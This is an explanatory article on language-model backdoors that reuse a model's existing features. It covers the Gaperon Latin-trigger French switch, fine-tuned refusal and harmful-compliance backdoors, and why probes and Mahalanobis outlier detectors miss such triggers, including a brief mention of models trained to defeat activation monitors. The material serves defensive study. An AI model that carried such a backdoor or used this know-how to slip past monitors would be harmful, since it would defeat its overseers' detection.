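# Detecting backdoors that reuse a model's genuine features: activation inspection compared with checks on training data

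## What is a backdoor that reuses genuine features, and where can a defender look for it?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style, a topic or any other property of the input. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor, because a tester would have to include the trigger by chance. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in 2017, in image classifiers. Later work extended them to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of public web text that strangers can edit.

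A feature-reusing backdoor relies on features (properties of the input that the model represents internally) that the model also uses on ordinary inputs. For example, a model that can write French already has internal machinery for French, and a backdoor that switches its output to French may use the same machinery. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) notes that many defences assume a planted behaviour leaves something irregular inside the model. That assumption may not hold for these backdoors, so a defender who inspects the model's internal activity may see nothing unusual. This raises the question of whether checking the training data would work better.

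### From poisoned sample to triggered output

The French example is a real case from *Gaperon* (2025), a report by Nathan Godey and colleagues on a family of English-French language models. The developers planted a harmless backdoor in the models for others to study, and a sequence of three Latin words triggers it.

To plant the backdoor, the developers added poisoned samples, training examples meant to create it, to the training data. Each sample is a passage of natural English that contains the trigger and then continues in French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one, a notice about a meeting for broadband providers that lists the invited organisations in English up to the trigger, then continues the list in French with schools and libraries. The developers used 25,600 such samples for the French trigger, and the models saw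 each one once, among trillions of tokens (the word pieces in which a model processes text). Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token well. Because French follows the trigger's three Latin words in these samples, the models learned to continue in French when given English text that ends in the trigger.

The usual measure of such a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as

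ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target ],

where x is a test input, T adds the trigger, f is the model and y_target is the attacker's chosen output. On 1,000 web documents that were not in the training data, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest Gaperon model, 98.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99.3% in the largest.

Attack success alone does not establish a backdoor, since a model that always wrote French would score 100%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two more figures for a similar English-to-German switch. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs on which the model stays in its original language. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a phrase that resembles the trigger, and it measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger.

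Poisoning can be dirty-label, where the poisoned samples carry wrong labels or answers, or clean-label, where every label or answer is correct. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, give an early example of dirty-label poisoning, a handwritten 7 with a small pixel pattern in the corner and the label "1". Guo and colleagues expect defenders who inspect the training set to spot mislabelled samples easily, but clean-label poisoning leaves no wrong labels for them to find.

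In a language model, the answer serves as the label. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trains small models to agree with the user's suggested answer when a trigger phrase is present, even if the user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito. This is dirty-label poisoning, because some of the training answers are false. The Gaperon samples are neither clearly clean-label nor clearly dirty-label. Their French is fluent, on topic and free of factual errors, but English web pages do not normally change language in mid-sentence.

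### Looking inside the model

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations differ from one input to the next. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the main channel for them is the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its results. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, according to Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, the list is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 32 layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at each layer, leaving out some normalisation, as

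x_next = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x)).

Because each layer only adds to the stream, an analyst can break the final state down into contributions from individual components.

Attention heads are among those components. For each token, a head computes how relevant every earlier token is and copies information from the relevant ones into the current token's stream. The feed-forward part of the layer works on each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the last position in the text, so the Latin trigger words can affect that prediction only if attention carries information from them to that position.

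A feature direction is a direction in activation space along which a model represents one property, such as "this text is French". Kulumba and colleagues estimate the French direction from pairs of French and English sentences, subtracting the English activation from the French one in each pair and averaging the differences. Projecting a new activation onto this direction gives a rough score for how strongly the model represents the text as French.

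A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Kulumba and colleagues trained one at each layer, on 30 pairs of sentences, to output the probability that a text is French. Probes take little compute to train, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a probe may detect a feature without showing the computation that uses it. A probe trained on ordinary French may also give a low score to an activation that leads to French output by another route.

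A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … ,

where each f is a feature direction, each a is the strength of that feature on the current input, nearly all the a's are zero, and b is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the a's, which keeps the sum short. Zhang and colleagues put the usual dictionary at 16 to 128 times the width of the stream, which for a stream of 4,096 numbers means roughly 65,000 to 524,000 features. With an SAE, unlike a probe, nobody has to decide beforehand which property to look for. But someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, and the reconstruction is never exact.

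All of these tools describe what is present in the activations. Activation patching tests what causes the output. The analyst runs the model once on the triggered text and saves its activations, then runs it again with the trigger spoiled, so that the output goes back to English. A third run repeats the spoiled one, except that a single component gets its saved activation back. If French returns, that component carries part of the signal. Kulumba and colleagues measure the effect with a score for French words minus a score for English words:

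recovery = (patched − spoiled) / (triggered − spoiled).

Suppose the score is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with the trigger spoiled, and 2.5 after the patch. Patching the component recovers 3.0 of the 6.0 points lost by spoiling the trigger, or 50%. Lasnier and colleagues caution that patching shows that a component is important but does not reveal the complete mechanism.

### Three senses of reuse

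The word "reuse" covers three different claims about a backdoor, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The trigger may be an ordinary property of text, in which case a defender who searches for a strange phrase will not find one. Das and colleagues separate triggers that consist of specific tokens from triggers that consist of meaning, such as any question about a certain politician. *GradSentry* (2026) adds grammatical structure and writing style, which can spread a trigger over a whole sentence. (Das and colleagues call token triggers "syntactic", while *GradSentry* uses that word for sentence structure.) A model has to represent who a question is about to answer it, so the feature exists before any poisoning and is equally active when a clean model receives the same question.

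A backdoor can also reuse components between the trigger and the output that already do the same sort of work on ordinary text. The trigger itself may be artificial, such as three Latin words. Lasnier and colleagues found that the attention heads that matter most for the Gaperon triggers overlap with the heads that matter for output language in general. The overlap may not extend along the whole path from trigger to output, since Kulumba and colleagues found that their probes classify the triggered text as English through much of the middle of the network.

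Finally, the poisoned data may evoke associations that the model already holds. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, innocuous answers that never openly mention a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The models still began to name the target as a favourite. When the target was Catholicism, they also named related terms such as Christianity, which looks more like a general change of attitude than a memorised word. The cause is unsettled. One hypothesis, from earlier work on a related effect, is that tokens in the data correlate with the target in ways a reader would not notice. The main experiments use no trigger, so they show poisoning without a backdoor, but Draganov and colleagues also built a version in which the attitude appears only after a passphrase.

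A backdoor can show one sense of reuse without the others. The Gaperon trigger is artificial and the French is visible in its poisoned samples, so any reuse is in the components. A backdoor that turns answers about a politician hostile has an ordinary trigger, but the hostile answers are visible in the training set. The passphrase version of *Phantom Transfer* has an artificial trigger and data that look harmless. Each sense of reuse therefore mainly hinders a different defence. An ordinary trigger is hard to find by searching for odd phrases, shared components make odd activations harder to find, and evoked associations are hard to notice by reading the data.

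### Where a defender can look

A defender can examine the training samples before or after training, the finished model, or the inputs that arrive while the model is in use. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known method for each. The spectral signatures method removes training samples that stand out in a model's learned representations. Neural Cleanse uses optimisation to try to reconstruct a trigger from a finished classifier. STRIP strongly perturbs an incoming input and measures how consistent the predictions remain.

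Which of these a defender can use depends on who trained the model. Guo and colleagues describe two cases. A developer who trains on data that others may have tampered with can check that data. A customer who receives a model from an untrusted trainer has no training set to check, but can examine the model and its inputs. Guo and colleagues use "data level" for defences that monitor run-time inputs, whereas Draganov and colleagues use "data-level" for defences that work on the training set.

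Checks that use the same signal can evaluate different things. Activation inspection evaluates a trained model, or an input to it, using the model's internal activity. A data-level check evaluates training samples, but it may also use activations, by feeding each sample to a network and looking for outliers in the result. Four of the data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tried work this way, using representations from a separate sentence-embedding model rather than the model in training. *GradSentry* also filters training samples, but by their gradients, the changes to the weights that each sample would produce.

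Defenders can check a finished model in similarly varied ways. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents two detectors. One uses attention, which tends to concentrate on the trigger in backdoored models, and the other uses the scores the model gives its possible outputs. Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted original, without running the suspect model, and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusually strong an effect the changes have on it.

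| What the check judges | Text or outputs | Activations | Weights or gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples | Word frequencies; another language model as judge | Outliers among representations | Gradient of each sample |
| Finished model | Abnormal output scores | Attention that drifts to a few tokens | Weight changes, token by token |
| Inputs at run time | Consistency of predictions under disturbance | Probe scores on the incoming text | – |

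### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags. Guo and colleagues report the true negative rate instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.

Suppose three poisoned samples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three poisoned samples and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones, so the true positive rate is 67% and the false positive rate is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third poisoned sample without flagging any more clean ones.

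AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad item above a random good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three poisoned and four clean samples form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The poisoned sample with a score of 0.9 ranks above all four clean samples, and those with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 each rank above three. The detector therefore ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

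A detector with a good AUROC can still be a poor filter, because poisoned samples are usually rare. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that triggers gibberish in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. If 250 samples were poisoned in a set of 52,000, the size of the instruction dataset that Draganov and colleagues used, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 225 of them, along with nearly 2,600 clean samples. About one flagged sample in twelve would be poisoned, and removing all the flagged samples would leave 25 poisoned ones in the data.

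## Do planted backdoors run on features the model already had?

The idea of making a backdoor out of ordinary material comes from work on image classifiers. The first attacks combined an artificial pattern with a wrong label, and a defender could look for either. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that poisoned images with correct labels (clean-label poisoning) can also plant a backdoor. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, instead replaced the artificial pattern with a combination of features the model already recognised. For example, a photograph of two particular people made a face-recognition model identify a third person. Two existing scanners failed to detect any of the backdoored models Lin and colleagues tested. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being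 much smaller than the natural features of a class, but two faces are not that small. Artificial Brain Stimulation looks for compromised neurons on the assumption that ordinary features barely activate them, but a composite trigger consists of ordinary features.

In a composite attack, the trigger reuses existing features by design. The Gaperon triggers are artificial Latin phrases that don't guarantee reuse, so researchers had to measure whether the models process them with mechanisms they already had. Two papers on the same models seem at first to reach opposite conclusions.

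### Attention heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters (1B, 8B and 24B). Besides the French backdoor, each model contains one that switches English text to German. It works almost as often, 98.3% of the time in the 8B model according to *Gaperon*. To find the mechanism behind the backdoors, Lasnier and colleagues made each comparison within a single poisoned model rather than between a poisoned model and a clean one, because poisoning may change a model in ways unrelated to how the trigger works.

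They first looked for the attention heads that respond to the trigger. For each language, they wrote ten fake triggers, Latin phrases that match the real one in length and in tokens per word. They cut 1,000 English passages after 20 to 100 words and added either the real trigger or a fake one to each. They averaged each head's output over all the inputs with the real trigger, which removes whatever the head was doing for one particular passage. Then they ran the model on inputs with a fake trigger and replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's average. If the replacement makes the first token of the French continuation more probable, the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one.

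In a second experiment, which used no triggers, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model a passage in either French or English, followed by the same French continuation. They then patched the average head outputs from the French passages into the runs on English ones to identify the heads that carry information about which language ordinary text is in. They repeated the experiment for German, Italian and Spanish.

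They compared the ten highest-ranking heads from each experiment, because no more than ten stood out. Their measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten have x heads in common, then

J = x / (20 − x).

In the 8B model, the index is 0.43 for German, which means six of the ten heads are on both lists (6 / 14 = 0.43). For French it is 0.33, or five heads. Across all three model sizes, the index ranges from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43. These figures come from the July 2026 version of the paper. The upper end was 0.66 in the first version.

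The 8B model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so two lists of ten heads chosen at random would share only about 0.1 heads on average (10 × 10 / 1,024). Lasnier and colleagues put the expected Jaccard index below 0.01 for every model size, and the probability of five or more shared heads below one in a million.

However, comparing the overlap with that of random lists is a weak test, because both experiments score a head by its effect on the same outcome, the probability that the next word is French or German. A head near the output that strongly affects this probability could rank high in both, whatever led the model to switch language. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary text influence the output language through some of the same heads, but weaker evidence about how the trigger reaches those heads.

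Much the same heads matter for Italian and Spanish as for French and German, even though the Gaperon developers planted no Italian or Spanish triggers. This rules out the explanation that poisoning created the heads and ordinary text then came to use them. The model seems to have a general set of heads for output language, which the triggers use. The two triggers also share heads with each other, and the overlap grows with model size, from three of ten in the 1B model to five in the 8B and six in the 24B.

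Lasnier and colleagues also removed the overlapping heads to test whether the model relied on them. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, and compared the result with removing random heads. Perplexity rose for German, both after the trigger and on ordinary text, but hardly changed for French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French. The evidence that the trigger depends on ordinary language heads is therefore stronger for German than for French.

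### The French trigger's path through the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger from input to output in the 8B model. They left out the German trigger because its results were too noisy to interpret. The noise was probably due to German making up less than 1% of the training data.

The trigger's three words make nine tokens, and attention has to bring information from all nine to the last position. This composition happens in layers 3 to 7. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger and then restored the original activation at the last position, one layer at a time. Restoring it at the first layers brought back little French, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. The effect is spread across many attention heads. No head accounts for more than about 3% of it, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.

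The trigger usually works even when its words are reordered, as long as each word stays intact. Five of the six possible word orders work at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal works 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens, however, removes most of the effect. French outweighs English in 12% of shuffled prompts, compared with 98% of triggered ones.

In the middle layers, 8 to 30, the signal is present but the French probes do not detect it. The probes classify ordinary French sentences as French at every layer. On triggered text, however, their estimated probability of French is close to zero from layer 17 to layer 26 and returns to about 1 only at the last layer. The switch to French still depends on the activation at the last position throughout. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced that activation with one from a run in which common English words stood in for the trigger,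 about 95% of the effect disappeared at every layer they tested.

They had first corrupted the trigger with random noise, the standard method, and measured reductions above 100%. But the noise produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters and fragments of code, in six of ten test cases, so the 95% figure is the better guide. The path had the same overall structure with both methods.

The feed-forward part of layer 31, the last layer, turns the signal into French words. Patching this component alone recovers about 63% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 makes the next largest contribution, 22%, but this varies widely between prompts. Switching off that layer's attention did not reliably stop the French output, so its role remains unclear.

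Kulumba and colleagues describe the middle stretch as a detour through a part of activation space orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, but their own check weakens this description. If that direction is real, the French-minus-English differences behind it should point roughly the same way across sentence pairs, and they do so only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss the signal, the differences vary so much in direction that their average means little. Kulumba and colleagues accept that those layers have no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to, and they base their argument on the patching experiments.

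The probe result has another limitation. The probes learned to tell French text from English text, and at the end of the trigger the model has processed English text and three Latin words, so "English" is a fair description of the input. An English prompt that asks for French would be a more telling comparison, since it also leads from English text to French output, but Kulumba and colleagues tested no such prompts. The probes therefore show that the signal does not look like French text, but not whether it looks like an ordinary request to switch to French.

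Later work by the same group, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), included that comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models and compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with samples of the pretraining data. At layer 15 of the 8B model, some features fired on nearly every triggered prompt and on almost nothing else. In the best of the settings they tried, switching off a selected group of features in the residual stream cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. So part of the signal in the middle of the network is specific to the trigger, and it controls the output. The autoencoders had an advantage because about 1% of their training examples contained a trigger, far more than the Gaperon models saw.

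### Do the two accounts conflict?

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components, whereas Kulumba and colleagues emphasise a route that language probes cannot detect. Both can be right if they describe different layers. In the 8B model, the three French heads where Lasnier and colleagues saw the clearest overlap are in layers 27 and 30, after the last layer at which the probes miss the signal, layer 26. On this reading, the model detects the trigger in its first few layers, carries a separate signal through the middle layers, and feeds that signal into its ordinary route to French near the output.

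Results from the end of the model support this. Antoun and colleagues looked for trigger features in the residual stream after layer 31 and found mostly signs of ordinary French. The best feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts, and the words it promoted were mainly common French function words. Switching off the selected features there did not stop the backdoor, and the share of French continuations rose from 71% to 77%. By that point the model has apparently already switched to French, and little distinguishes triggered French output from any other.

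Kulumba and colleagues report that, apart from layer 17, no single component in layers 8 to 30 adds much to the signal, yet the overlapping heads in layers 27 and 30 are in that range. The most likely explanation for this discrepancy is that ranking heads doesn't measure the size of their effects. Ten heads can rank above a thousand others and still carry a small part of the total effect, which Lasnier and colleagues list among the limits of the Jaccard index. Their removal experiment supports this explanation, since the 8B model produced French about as well without the overlapping heads. The papers also used different substitutes for the real trigger and different measures of French. They do agree about layer 17, where Lasnier and colleagues found a head that responds to both the French and the German trigger.

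For French in the 8B model, the late heads are probably a real but minor overlap between the backdoor and ordinary French. Most of the conversion to French happens in the last feed-forward block. The evidence that ordinary French uses this block in the same way is indirect. Kulumba and colleagues measured the block's contribution on triggered text, and they infer the shared use mainly from the probes, which classify triggered text as French again at the last layer.

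Even a large overlap in heads would not prove that the trigger and ordinary French use the same feature direction, because a head can add different vectors to the residual stream on different inputs. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a head adds (3, 0) on French text and (1, 2.5) after the trigger. If both additions make French more likely, the head can be on both top-ten lists. But a detector that reads only the first coordinate, where French text shows up, would get 1 after the trigger instead of 3 and miss the larger second coordinate.

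Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists of numbers point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In the example it is

(3 × 1 + 0 × 2.5) / (3 × 2.69) = 0.37.

Lasnier and colleagues report the same figure, 0.37, for French in the 8B model. They compared the average output of the most strongly overlapping head after the trigger with its average output on ordinary French. A similarity of 0.37 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. Across the other sizes and languages, the similarity ranges from 0.13, for French in the 1B model, to 0.80. The similarity between the head's French and German outputs was closer to zero, so the head does not add the same thing every time. The two French outputs have something in common, but most of what the head adds after the trigger lies outside the direction it uses for ordinary French.

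A low overlap between heads would not prove that a backdoor has its own direction either, because different heads can add to the same direction. To settle this, an analyst has to compare the directions themselves, layer by layer, but the natural French direction is too unstable in this model's middle layers for that.

### Backdoors from fine-tuning

The Gaperon backdoors come from pretraining and only change the language of the model's output. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by fine-tuning them. One makes the model label world news as sport, another makes it refuse every request with a fixed sentence, and another makes it comply with harmful requests.

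To find the attention heads responsible for the attacker's output, Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output over triggered inputs, inserted the average into a run on an untriggered input, and measured how much more probable the attacker's output became. Most of the roughly 1,000 heads had a negligible effect, but a few had a large one. For example, a head in layer 30 of Llama-2 raised the probability of each word of the fixed refusal by about 20%. They then set the outputs of the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3% of the total, to zero and tested the triggers again.

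| Backdoor | Llama-2-7B: attack success before → after | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success before → after |
|---|---|---|
| World news labelled as sport | 100% → 9.7% | 91.9% → 30.7% |
| Fixed refusal | 100% → 69.5% | 100% → 90.6% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 75.8% → 3.5% | 78.9% → 54.3% |

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), the later conference version, says that removing about 3% of attention heads cuts attack success by over 90%. In the 2025 results, this holds for two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, removing heads barely weakened the fixed-refusal backdoor.

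Even the partial success against the fixed refusal in Llama-2 may not be real. Yu and colleagues counted the attack as successful only when the model gave the exact refusal sentence. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, closely reproduced their numbers for the refusal backdoor and then examined the outputs that had not been counted. Many of the uncounted Llama-2 outputs were refusals in slightly different words, and with those included the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests.

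A small number of important heads is not in itself evidence of reuse. Yu and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the backdoor but, unlike Lasnier and colleagues, did not compare them with the heads that the models use for ordinary tasks. In the replication, setting the top heads to zero made both models answer untriggered requests less well and refuse some harmless ones, and in Qwen2.5 the damage started at two heads. This suggests that the models also use those heads for ordinary tasks. But removing any heads may do some harm, so a comparison with randomly chosen heads is needed to show that these matter more than most.

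Unlike the French probes, the probes in *Backdoor Attribution* learned to recognise the trigger rather than the behaviour it causes, because Yu and colleagues trained them on triggered and untriggered inputs. They were 90% to 100% accurate from layer 1 onward in both models and for all three backdoors. A probe for the trigger can therefore detect a signal that a probe for the output misses. However, a defender must already have examples of the trigger to train such a probe, and the probe may simply be recognising the trigger's words, which would also leave traces in a clean model's activations.

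Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the 32 heads and called the result a backdoor vector. Subtracting it from the activations at one well-chosen layer of Llama-2 brought attack success below 5% for all three backdoors, although in the replication this restored fewer than half of the good answers for the fixed-refusal backdoor. The vector worked in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27. This loosely resembles the French trigger, whose signal also exists separately from the output until late in the network, but any change made so late has few layers left to act on it.

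Other backdoors may be built differently inside the model. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports that dirty-label and clean-label backdoors rely on different mixes of features. A backdoor also does not need to reuse the model's existing features. The Lazarus method, from the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on dormant neurons that contribute almost nothing to the model's normal predictions. A weight audit without a clean reference model flagged 91.4% of the altered test models at a false positive rate of 9.7%.

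### Would a harmful backdoor work the same way?

Language switching is unusually easy to build from existing features, because the Gaperon models routinely write French and nothing in their training discourages it. Antoun and colleagues point out that a harmful backdoor may instead have to trigger behaviour that safety training normally suppresses. They expect the last stage of the path to depend on which behaviour the backdoor triggers.

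There is little evidence on harmful outputs. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* found that in models that switch to toxic language, the feed-forward parts of the early layers matter most, together with the initial token embeddings. In the Gaperon model, the feed-forward part that matters most is in the last layer. The two kinds of backdoor may therefore differ, but the contrast could also come from differences in the studies' models and methods. The harmful-compliance backdoor in *Backdoor Attribution* nearly disappeared from Llama-2 after 32 heads were removed but kept more than two thirds of its success in Qwen2.5, so even one type of harmful backdoor may depend on a few heads in one model and not in another.

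A direct test would use a harmful backdoor and again compare the heads that respond to the trigger with those active when the model does the same harmful thing without the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues leave this for future work. They say the key open question for interpretability-based defences is whether harmful backdoors reuse a model's existing circuits or need their own.

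## Why does a search for unusual activations miss some backdoors?

A defender who does not know what a backdoor does cannot train a probe for it. The usual alternative is outlier detection, in which the defender records a model's activations on trusted inputs and flags any new input whose activations differ too much from them. This can expose an unknown backdoor if the trigger produces activations that ordinary text does not. It can miss a backdoor that reuses the model's genuine features, because the resulting activations may be common in ordinary text.

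### Distance from normal

A standard measure of how unusual an activation is, the Mahalanobis distance, has the formula

D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ].

Here x is the activation on the new input, μ is the mean activation on the trusted inputs, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where trusted activations vary little and less weight where they vary a lot. For a single direction, the formula reduces to the number of standard deviations between the new value and the mean. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted a detector of this kind by running trusted prompts through a model and computing the mean and covariance of the activations at each layer.

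Reuse can hide a backdoor from this measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose a trigger always moves the activation by 3 units. If it moves along a direction that ordinary text barely uses, where activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, the new value is 3 / 0.2 = 15 standard deviations from the mean, which almost any threshold would catch.

Now suppose the trigger moves the activation by the same 3 units along the model's French direction. The trusted inputs include both French and English, so values in this direction vary widely, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. They also follow the language of the surrounding text closely. Let a second number, the context language, be positive for French and negative for English, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with the French direction. For an English passage with a context of −1, the expected value in the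 French direction is

0.95 × 2 × (−1) = −1.9.

The trigger raises it to −1.9 + 3 = 1.1, which is only 1.1 / 2 = 0.55 standard deviations from the overall mean. Many harmless French passages would score higher.

However, 1.1 is an unusual value for an English passage. Among inputs with the same context, the activation along the French direction has a standard deviation of only 2 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.62, so 1.1 is about 4.8 standard deviations from what the context predicts. A reused feature can therefore have a value that is abnormal for its context but looks normal when the feature is checked alone.

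The full Mahalanobis formula takes context into account because its covariance matrix includes the correlation between the two numbers in the example. It gives a distance of 4.9 with the trigger and 1.0 without it. A simplified version that treats the numbers as independent gives 1.1 with the trigger and 1.4 without it, so it rates the triggered passage as more normal.

Even the full formula can miss the signal in a real model, which has thousands of coordinates. If 4,096 coordinates followed a normal distribution, the squared distance of an ordinary input would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The shift in the little-used direction adds about 225 (15²), or roughly two and a half standard deviations, while the shift in the French direction adds about 23 (4.8²), or a quarter of a standard deviation. Real activations don't follow a normal distribution exactly, but the calculation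 shows how ordinary variation across thousands of coordinates can hide one unusual relationship.

The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and Johnston and colleagues note that their datasets were small compared with the number of dimensions.

### Strange words and ordinary meanings

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested a Mahalanobis distance detector on two kinds of trigger that produce the same fixed hostile sentence. One trigger is an artificial tag in the prompt. Once the models had learned it well, the detector's AUROC was 0.94 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.97 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The other trigger required the Gemma model to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. The AUROC fell to 0.55,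 close to chance, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

Like the trigger probes in *Backdoor Attribution*, the detector may be responding partly to the tag rather than the backdoor. That can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC in the Gemma model rose from 0.78 to 0.94 as training on the tag continued. The biography trigger contains no strange text, and "software engineer" is one ordinary value among many, like the French value in the example. The two tests also differed in prompt format and amount of training, so the comparison is imperfect. The biography backdoor did leave some trace in the model, since Keenan and colleagues' own method, which compares how inputs depend on the weights, reached 0.98 on it. Researchers have also trained models to defeat activation monitors.

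Johnston and colleagues found further evidence that outlier detectors rely on surface cues. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another, so the names worked much like triggers. An earlier version of the dataset had used only "Alice" for correct answers and "Bob" for faulty ones. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted data. For Mistral 7B, the change improved detection on only one task and made it much worse on many, so part of the earlier success had evidently come from recognising "Alice".

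With the larger set of names, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was often close to perfect on arithmetic. But on Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was 0.49 for judging city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty behaviour on both tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

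Changing the outlier score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours in the trusted data, and at 0.99 with those of one that counts SAE features never active on trusted data. On Llama, a Mahalanobis distance that ignores covariance scored 0.729, barely below the full version. The simplified version used SAE features and the full version used raw activations, so this comparison doesn't show that covariance is unimportant.

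### Orthogonality and linearity

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues give a more general explanation of why defences fail. They studied 14 attacks and 12 defences, all on image classifiers, and argue that whether a defence works depends on how the backdoor relates to the model's main task.

Models can learn a backdoor faster than their main task. In a classifier with a small patch as the trigger, attack success had reached 100% after 10 passes through the training data, while accuracy on clean images was still 71%. Clean accuracy took up to 100 passes to reach 94%. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat training as two tasks in sequence, with the model learning the backdoor first and the main task afterwards.

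Orthogonality describes how independent the two tasks are. The angle between the gradient for triggered images, g_b, and the gradient for clean images, g_c, measures this independence:

angle = arccos[ g_b · g_c / (|g_b| |g_c|) ].

This is an angle between changes to the weights, not between directions in activation space. If the weights are θ_b after the model has learned the backdoor and θ_c after it has learned the main task, the output on a triggered image x_b changes by approximately

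∇f(x_b) · (θ_c − θ_b).

When the two factors are orthogonal, their product is zero and the backdoor survives the rest of training intact. But neurons that carry an independent backdoor contribute little to the model's other behavior, so a defender can remove or retrain them without harming the model much. Zhang and colleagues treat an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal in practice.

Linearity measures how closely the response of the affected part of the network follows a straight line. Zhang and colleagues identified the neurons most responsible for the backdoor, added random noise to their inputs and fitted a linear relationship between the changes in input and output. The score is the quality of the fit, where 1 is perfect. They argue that a strong trigger drives neurons into the range where their response is linear. A single flat boundary can then separate triggered images from clean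 ones, and statistical defences look for this kind of separation.

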